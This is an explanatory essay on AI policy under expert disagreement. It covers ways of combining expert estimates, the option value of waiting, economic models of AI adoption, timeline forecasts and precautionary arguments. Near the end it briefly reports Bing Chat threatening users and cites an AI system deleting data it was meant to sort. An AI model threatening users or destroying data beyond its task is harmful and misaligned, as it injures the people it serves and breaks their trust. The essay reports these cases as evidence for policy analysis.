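Lohn wants experts to report their ignorance separately instead of including it in a probability. He represents each expert's view as three numbers that add up to one, written [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is 1 − N, the portion that the evidence against it doesn't rule out.

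Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. One face has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. If asked for a probability, someone might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. That is C divided by C + N, which doesn't depend on how many faces are hidden.

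A probability of 0.25 could therefore come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], an expert with no ignorance who thinks catastrophe fairly implausible, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an expert who knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. Lohn shows that even the 250-fold gap between sceptics and the worried group is compatible with equal belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and the extent of their ignorance. Nobody asked the real groups the questions that would have settled whether this describes them, but Lohn doesn't think it does, because their arguments suggest that the worried group saw more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics saw more against it.

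Combining triplets takes more care than averaging. Lohn imagines two experts who put their confidence in a catastrophe at 0.15 and 0.20. A simple average is 0.175, but in his approach the combined figure depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 0.85 and 0.80.

If both are fully informed, the remainder is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, and the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying them gives three products:

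- Agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- Conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042, and plausibility is the same. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

If the remainder is ignorance instead, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict and the two rules give the same result. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.32 and its plausibility is 1.

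Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is fully informed in principle but only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
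| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

A minister given both a belief number and a plausibility number still has to choose which to act on. In the illustrative table, a ban was worth its cost if the probability was above one in three. If the remainder is ignorance, a minister who goes by belief will narrowly reject the ban, and one who goes by plausibility will adopt it. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". It could as easily produce small belief numbers that opponents of a measure would quote.

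### Why independence drives the result

Dempster's figure of 0.042 is lower than either expert's estimate because, when the experts report no ignorance, his rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. An expert who began at 50% and came down to 15% or 20% must have seen strong evidence against a catastrophe. If the two experts saw different evidence, the minister should count both sets, and the combined estimate should be lower than either expert's.

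The experts' starting estimates matter as much as their independence. If both experts had begun at 1% and gone up to 15% and 20%, they would have seen strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining their two separate sets of evidence by Bayes' rule would give 81%. The same pair of final estimates can lead to 4% or 81%, depending on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence.

If both experts have read the same articles but interpret them differently, the second adds no new evidence, and multiplying would count the articles twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for that case. It gives about 0.174 if the original 0.15 and 0.20 are treated as probabilities, almost the same as the plain average. AI experts share so much of their evidence that logarithmic pooling is probably closer to the right treatment for most panels. Dempster's and Yager's rules suit advisers who have looked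 at different evidence, such as an engineer with access to one company's internal tests and a biologist who has studied how hard a pathogen is to make.

Lohn accepts that the wide variation in results between rules is an important shortcoming of his proposal, that no rule is always best and that some cases lead to paradoxes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous paradox, which can be adapted to an AI accident. One investigator is 99% sure that sabotage caused it, another is 99% sure that a software bug did, and each gives faulty hardware a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they conflict, which leaves the hardware as the certain cause.

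He also warns that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that ministers should be equally sceptical of them. They might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of a claim. His main argument for them is that they communicate uncertainty better. Ministers can get much of that benefit by asking his two questions about the strength of the evidence, without using the combination rules.

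### When experts anticipate the decision

Koundouri and colleagues use the term "deferential ambiguity" for a policymaker's uncertainty about which expert to defer to. In their model of climate policy, the experts face this uncertainty too, because future emissions depend on what the policymaker does, which depends on whose forecast the policymaker believes. Each expert therefore has to guess whether the policymaker will defer to them, to a rival, to a mixture of the two or to nobody.

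The experts' guesses about how strongly the policymaker will respond affect emissions. If both experts overestimate the response, they forecast smaller changes in emissions, the policymaker does less, and emissions vary less than they would have with a single well-informed expert. If both underestimate it, emissions vary more. On average, emissions still move in the direction that society wants. These results come from a very simplified model, but with AI, too, experts' forecasts depend on the policy response they expect and also influence that response.

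Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if the government waits and 10% if it acts, and considers both choices equally likely. If asked for a single probability, the expert will say 25%. A minister who uses that figure to assess waiting will underestimate the danger, because it already factors in a 50% chance that the government will act. Asking for a separate estimate for each option avoids this problem, as Saeri and colleagues did when they asked their panel about a future with additional safeguards and one without.

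Experts' track records are harder to judge because their warnings can change what happens. If a warning leads a government to act and the harm never happens, the expert who gave it may look like an alarmist.

### Advice from experts with an agenda

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a decision maker who consults well-informed experts with their own preferences about the outcome. In their model, a single biased expert withholds a substantial amount of information. For example, an AI company might always want slightly looser rules than the minister does. The minister knows this and discounts what the company says, so the company can't make a precise and honest report believable, and the minister learns only roughly how dangerous the company's model is.

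Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second expert after the first never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Letting experts with opposite biases rebut each other may even bring out everything they know. On this view, a minister should pair an AI company with one of its critics instead of hearing from two companies.

A later paper, *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, reaches a different conclusion under different assumptions. In its model, a second expert can help even if that expert is at least as biased as the first, and the decision maker does better with two experts whose biases are equal than with two whose biases are opposite. So whether a minister should pair experts with opposite biases depends on how the consultation works.

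Krishna and Morgan's analysis fits some AI questions better than others. A company knows what its internal tests found, and a critic who has left the company may know too, so a debate between them could reveal the results. Neither of them knows the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Their disagreement about that may be sincere, and further debate can't give the minister an answer that neither of them has. The minister would also need to know which way each adviser leans, which is hard to tell when a company might want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its competitors.

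## The value of waiting for more evidence

If questioning the experts doesn't show the minister who is right, waiting for more evidence might. A minister who waits this year can still act next year, perhaps knowing more. The earlier calculations left this out because they treated the choice as final. Option value is the benefit of postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known. People often cite it as a reason to wait before regulating, but it can also be a reason to regulate, because technologies can be as hard to undo as rules.

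### Two decisions that are hard to undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop a natural area without knowing how much people will value it in future. Suppose a dam looks slightly more valuable than the valley it would flood. If the government waits, it can still build the dam after learning more about the valley, but once it has built the dam, it can't use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the government should require more than a slight advantage before building, even if it isn't averse to risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners make irreversible decisions too readily when they treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain.

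Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

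Binding AI regulation is partly irreversible. A company that rebuilds its products to satisfy a licensing law can't recover the money if the legislature repeals the law a year later. Widespread use of an AI system can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Option value therefore favours postponing whichever step is harder to reverse, and policymakers have to work out whether that is regulation or widespread use.

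### What one period of waiting is worth

In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a rule costing 5 units halves its probability. If the minister now thinks the sceptic's 0.1% and the worried expert's 25% are equally likely to be right, acting now costs 11.275 units on average and never acting costs 12.55. The minister would act if those were the only options.

Now suppose the minister can wait one period and then learn which expert is right. If it's the sceptic, the minister drops the rule and faces an expected loss of 0.1. If it's the worried expert, the minister adopts the rule late, when it has lost a share *k* of its protection. (Perhaps a developer has published a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, or the catastrophe has already happened.) The rule would have prevented an expected loss of 12.5 and now prevents only 12.5(1 − *k*), so the total loss is 17.5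 + 12.5*k*. The average cost of waiting is

$$\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(17.5+12.5k)=8.8+6.25k.$$

This is lower than 11.275 if *k* is below about 0.4. The minister could lose more than a third of the rule's protection and still gain by waiting, because there is an even chance of never having to pay for the rule.

That is a surprisingly strong case for waiting, but it assumes that the evidence will arrive. If the period ends with the dispute unsettled, the minister faces the same choice with a weaker rule. With *k* at 0.1, the average loss from waiting is 9.425 if the dispute is settled and about 11.9 if it isn't, so waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of settling it is above about 25%. The required chance rises quickly with *k*.

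| Share of protection lost by waiting (*k*) | Chance of settling the dispute needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.4 | waiting can't win |

Even 25% looks optimistic for a short period, since the best question forecasters found in the 2023 experiment was expected to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%. The minister doesn't need certainty, only evidence strong enough to change the decision. With *k* at 0.1, the minister would drop the rule only if confidence in the worried expert fell from 50% to below about 44%. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower that confidence only to 49%, so a minister who waited for that reassurance would adopt the same rule ten years late.

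The example also assumes that the minister can't recover any of the rule's cost after adopting it. Suppose instead that the minister will learn who is right whether or not the rule is adopted, and can recover 80% of the cost by repealing it if it proves unnecessary. Acting now then costs only about 9.3 on average, and waiting is better only if *k* is below 0.08. If repeal recovered the full cost, waiting would never be better. Opponents who argue that a rule would be impossible to repeal therefore raise a relevant objection, which supporters can answer by adding an expiry date.

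A cheap measure can also improve the evidence. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the chance of settling the dispute is only 20%. Waiting then costs about 11.4, and acting now is better. A reporting duty that costs 0.1 and doubles the chance to 40% would lower the total cost of waiting to about 11.0. The minister does best to impose the reporting duty now and postpone the more expensive rule.

### How ambiguity changes the timing

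These figures are averages, and a minister who dislikes ambiguity would judge the timing differently. Under the maxmin rule, the worst case is 17.5 for acting now and 17.5 + 12.5*k* for waiting, so the minister acts now if waiting would lose any protection. Waiting is attractive because the sceptic might be right, but that possibility doesn't improve the worst case. The smooth model is less extreme. With α at 0.1, the minister will wait only if *k* is below about 0.09, compared with 0.4 for a minister who averages.

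Ambiguity aversion can also favour waiting. In their 2007 paper *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki studied a firm considering an irreversible investment. More ambiguity about future profits lowered the value of the opportunity but made the firm more willing to wait, because investing would commit it to an income with unknown odds.

Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang explained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011) why ambiguity aversion can either speed up or delay action. It depends on whether the outcome of committing or the outcome of waiting is more ambiguous. When the experts disagree only about the danger, waiting is the more ambiguous option, so ambiguity aversion speeds up the rule. If economists also disagree about whether the rule costs 1 or 20, the worst case of acting now rises to 32.5. A minister who waits and learns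 the true cost can abandon an expensive rule, so the worst case of waiting stays at 25, and a maxmin minister will wait.

### Where the evidence comes from

Several economists have modelled how a regulator should deal with AI while still learning about its harms. In their papers, "delay" mostly means holding back the technology, so a finding in favour of delay usually supports action by the regulator.

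Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If a disaster comes, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back. Society learns simply because time passes. If the initial probability that a disaster is coming is μ(0), and such a disaster would arrive at rate λ, then after *t* years without one the probability is given by

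$$\frac{\mu(t)}{1-\mu(t)}=\frac{\mu(0)}{1-\mu(0)}\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The best policy is to restrict adoption at first, start with the least dangerous sectors, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. The equations imply that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years.

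If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it also means greater damage, and the benefits grow so much over time that a short delay hardly matters. The size of this effect depends on the 4% discount rate. At that rate, the present value of damage is 500 times the first year's damage if damage grows at 3.8% a year, but about 71 times if it grows at 2.6%. A minister should trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 60 years.

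Private firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date. They show that a suitable restriction of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone.

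The model assumes that society learns equally quickly whether everyone or nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use, in which harm becomes visible only when people adopt AI. For instance, a lab might find that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it can't easily discover what happens to a school system when every pupil has one.

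Gans's model has two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes it more likely that any harm will be detected. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If adoption revealed nothing about harm, a regulator should allow AI when the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. These values give the following levels of adoption in the first period.

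| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | full | full | about 53% |
| 26% | none | full | about 47% |

When adoption is reversible, learning by use favours releasing AI quickly, and even a regulator who expects a loss in the first period may allow it to learn about the harm. In this example, full adoption is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 39%. (The printed formula for this limit has a sign error and would give 61%.) When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a slightly pessimistic one should allow some use instead of none. As a result, two regulators whose estimates of the chance of harm fall on opposite sides of 25% choose almost the same policy.

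Gans's argument concerns harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a society can observe and survive. It doesn't apply to human extinction itself, because nobody would be left to learn from it. It could still apply to the risk of extinction if smaller accidents gave reliable warning, but experts disagree about whether they would.

If a government invests in limiting the damage from AI, for example through better cyber-security, it has less to gain from discovering a reversible harm early through use of the technology. Gans also recommends supporting a variety of AI designs, because a regulator who discovers that one design is harmful can do more if a safer alternative already exists.

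### Who sees the evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator and the developers see the same evidence and agree about what it means. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their product does to others, and that the regulator can't observe exactly how optimistic they are.

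This optimism undermines a standard remedy, making companies pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a product would bring its developer a profit of 10 and might do 100 units of damage to other people. If society puts the chance of that damage at 25%, it expects to lose 25. A developer who puts it at 0.1% expects to pay 0.1 and releases the product anyway. The regulator could set a higher tax in advance to offset the developer's optimism, but then every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic and pay less.

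Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control works better. The regulator either approves the product immediately or first requires a test on a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society, as society judges it. The regulator allows immediate release when uncertainty about harm is low, but when it is high, permits a smaller test than an optimistic developer would choose, because the test itself exposes people to harm. Regulators already use this approach for financial products and self-driving cars.

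The result assumes that the regulator can reverse a limited release and that both sides see the test results. These assumptions may fail for the most advanced systems. The model also assumes that the regulator has a single settled opinion of the danger, so it doesn't help a minister whose advisers are divided. Whether the regulator should intervene depends on its own uncertainty, while its disagreement with developers affects which measure it should use.

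In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator who can't see what a developer learns as the work advances. Progress is irreversible in the model, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, how fast, or whether learning is possible at all, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities.

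That policy charges a fixed fee for risky research, adds no further tax as the research advances, and stops it at a set limit. Below the limit, a developer who discovers something alarming has no tax incentive to ignore it or continue. If the developer wants to stop, the regulator would too, because developers in the model always prefer to go further than society does.

The limit addresses cases where a developer is optimistic enough to continue but society would want it to stop. Suppose the next stage of research would gain everyone 1 unit if the technology is safe. If it's harmful, the developer would lose 2 units and society 10. The developer will continue as long as the chance of harm is below 33%, but society would want to stop at anything above 9%. Without a limit, the developer could continue for years while the chance of harm is in between, slightly reassured by each year without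 a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the eventual loss to society could then be arbitrarily large.

The drawback is that the limit also stops a developer with excellent evidence that the technology is safe. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit, but only in response to what it has learned itself. A company's assurance that its new model is harmless shouldn't be enough. Governments therefore have a strong reason to employ their own technical experts, because they can relax the limit only as fast as they learn.

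| Model | Where evidence comes from | Can the technology be withdrawn? | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Not in every sector | Hold adoption back and speed it up later |
| Gans | Watching AI in use | Both cases | Allow fast adoption if reversible, partial adoption if not |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Tests that everyone sees | Yes | Require a test, then approve or withdraw |
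| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Development, seen mainly by the developer | No | Set a hard limit |

Only Gans's reversible case gives the minister much reason to wait. The other models support binding measures because some harm is permanent or because developers' incentives differ from society's, and neither problem goes away while the government gathers evidence. However, all four models concentrate on technology that is hard to withdraw and largely leave out one of the main arguments for waiting, which is that rules can also be hard to repeal.

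Gans could be right about one kind of AI, and Koh and Sanguanmoo about another. A tutoring program on a company's own servers fits Gans's reversible case fairly well. A model whose weights anyone can download is closer to the case Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. A minister who treats AI as one technology will apply the wrong model to some of it.

### How fast the opportunity may be closing

How much is lost by waiting depends heavily on *k*, and forecasters disagree about how soon AI could make a rule ineffective. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They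 also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model abilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

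Suppose a rule would become useless once AI surpassed top experts. For a minister who plans to wait until the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast would then put *k* between 0.35 and 0.65. At 0.35, waiting would be better than acting now only if the chance of settling the dispute by then were above about 82%. Over most of the range, waiting would not be better even if the dispute were certain to be settled by then.

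Other forecasts imply a much lower *k*. The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, but less than two weeks later he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that superintelligence that year is unlikely. METR studied the automation of AI research, he points out, which doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

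Tadepalli is particularly sceptical of informal polls in which Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this is consistent with a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the polls, but it doesn't account for the faster rise in test scores.

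In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against both plans that work only if one arrives that year and plans that assume one won't.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from earlier in the year, gave a far later date for general human-level AI. The panel's median forecast was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article comparing AI forecasts. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. If the chance of reaching that level were the same every year, a median of 2050 would imply about a 3% chance by the end of 2027. Waiting would then need only about an 8% chance of settling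 the dispute.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and recent forecasts of this kind have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been unstable. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario for 2027. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Their most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now think has happened.

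A forecast that can change this much in three months is a weak basis for assuming either that 2027 is the last chance to act or that there are decades left. The minister also shouldn't simply average the forecasts, because *k* matters only if the worried expert is right about the danger. If very rapid progress is part of what makes AI dangerous, the relevant *k* is higher than the average forecast suggests.

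METR's report also suggests that new evidence may not readily settle such disputes. METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff, yet Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project drew different conclusions from the result. The public version of the report omits the evidence for one of its central claims, that faster growth in training computing power can't explain the acceleration. A minister who waits for more reports like this one may get them quickly and still face a divided panel.

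The minister can reduce *k* without adopting the rule, for example by drafting the legislation and hiring the inspectors in advance. Suppose there is an even chance of settling the dispute. If waiting would lose 30% of the rule's protection, the minister should act now, at an average cost of 11.275. If preparation cut the loss to 10%, waiting would cost about 10.7. The preparation would therefore be worth up to 0.6 units, about an eighth of the rule's cost.

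## Arguments for and against precaution

A minister who can't rely on forecasts or on experts agreeing in time may want a rule that needs neither. The precautionary principle is the obvious candidate, but different versions of it give different advice when experts disagree.

### Weak, moderate and strong versions

Governments endorsed the weak version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A minister who accepts this can't reject a licensing bill merely because experts disagree, but can still reject it as not cost-effective. That judgement depends on which expert is right. On the illustrative figures in the first section, licensing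 is worth its cost if the worried expert is right but not if the sceptic is.

Under the moderate version of the precautionary principle, a credible warning of serious harm is a reason to act. Supporters of a measure have to show that the warning is credible, but not that it is correct, so a sceptic's disagreement isn't enough to defeat the measure.

The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes a risky activity. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, in which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists took this position. Under this version, AI developers would have to show that their systems are safe before going ahead.

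When neither expert can show the other to be wrong, their disagreement favours whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and the test is whether it is above 1%. If the government has to prove that it is, it can't rule out the sceptic's estimate, so the minister waits. If developers have to prove that it isn't, they can't rule out the worried expert's estimate, so the government holds back the technology, even though the evidence is the same.

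*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle partly because it gives firms a clear duty to research the risks of their products. That is a good argument for AI, where developers hold much of the evidence. But no test could show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a government that shifts the burden of proof to developers has to state how much proof is enough. Otherwise, it has in effect imposed a ban.

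### The precautionary argument, premise by premise

The moderate version supports a simple argument for acting on AI:

1. The harm would be severe and irreversible.
2. Some credible experts think it plausible.
3. Protection is affordable.
4. So the government should act, even though other experts disagree.

Human extinction clearly satisfies the first premise, but many outcomes that surveys call catastrophic don't, since a country can recover from a $100 billion loss. The choice of outcome also affects the second premise. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment thought a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years far more likely than an existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone who takes the severity from the narrow definition and the probability from the broad one hasn't shown that any single harm is both that severe and that likely.

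The second premise doesn't specify how many experts are enough, and the argument doesn't need a majority. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson relies on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a bare majority at best gave that estimate, and only a minority did on some versions of the question.

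Suppose some experts put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the rest put it at 0.1%, and the minister averages their estimates. On the illustrative figures, licensing is worth its cost once about one expert in ten gives the higher estimate. The share of worried experts doesn't change whether the reporting duty or the ban is worth its cost. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, licensing would need fewer than one worried expert in a hundred, and the ban about one in eight. No fixed share of experts makes a harm plausible enough to act on, because the share needed depends on the measure and the stakes.

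If the stakes are unlimited, a single expert's warning could justify almost any precaution. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, describes a similar approach to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials had to act on the "smallest significant chance" of a catastrophe. This approach saves officials from analysing the risk endlessly, but it also removes their reason to find out how large the chance is. A minister can avoid this problem by asking whether the reasons for a warning survive criticism and whether the experts who give it reached their views independently.

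The third premise is true of some measures but doubtful for others. A reporting duty costs little, while a ban could delay a country's medical and economic progress by years. The argument also has an unstated premise, that the measure wouldn't create a comparable danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that limiting who can build powerful AI would make many products depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect all those products. The precautionary argument therefore supports modest measures much better than it supports a ban.

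### The case for requiring stronger evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had already disputed the second premise. They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction caused by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only with a good track record.

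Some critics argue that even a good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are reliable, because forecasters can exaggerate such risks with almost no effect on their scores. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, and the other does so too, except that they report 1% for any event less likely than that. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

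This objection is strong against an estimate of 1% but weaker against one of 25%. By the objection's own formula, a few hundred forecasts would be enough to detect a forecaster who never went below 25%. But they would not reveal one who exaggerated only the risk from AI, so a worried expert's record on other questions is weak evidence about whether their AI estimate is too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions bears the burden of proof. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He adds that experts can estimate the probability of each step towards extinction from precedents, such as an AI system that deleted data it was meant to sort, or the species that humans have wiped out. These precedents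 are a reason to take the danger seriously, but small differences in the estimates for each step change the overall probability too much for it to be reliable.

Unreliable estimates of AI risk don't show that the risk is small. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that such a confident prediction is hard to reconcile with their scepticism about forecasts.

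They later took a less absolute position than "wait for proof". In 2025 they recommended policies that would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want stronger justification the more a measure relies on anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria, voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification, while lasting restrictions on who can have powerful AI need a lot. They doubt such restrictions would gain more than a few months, because models that anyone can download are so close behind the best ones.

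The best-known demand for evidence is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, Arora, Narayanan and colleagues. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they didn't define either phrase. They also called for more transparency and for a blueprint setting out in advance how policy should respond to particular capabilities or harms.

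Bommasani and 19 other scholars returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they focused on how policymakers can increase the evidence now. They recommended requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and acknowledged that people have sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Given these statements, a minister can't cite either group as opposing all binding measures until experts agree.

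### How a high standard can prevent evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded to the 2024 version of the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They fear that a high standard of evidence could block the rules that would produce that evidence.

Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid writing down dangers, since a company can lose a court case over a document showing that an engineer knew about a defect. Without a duty to investigate and record risks, a company may be better off not knowing about them.

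Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries called for more research long after there was good reason to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The warnings were right in both cases, so these examples can't show how often such warnings are wrong. As a counterexample, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American government's restrictions on encryption software, which it imposed for fear that the software would help criminals. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

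Casper and colleagues argue that how much evidence a rule needs depends on what kind of rule it is. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, whereas process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think the same poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and assessing risks.

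### Whether process rules escape the dispute

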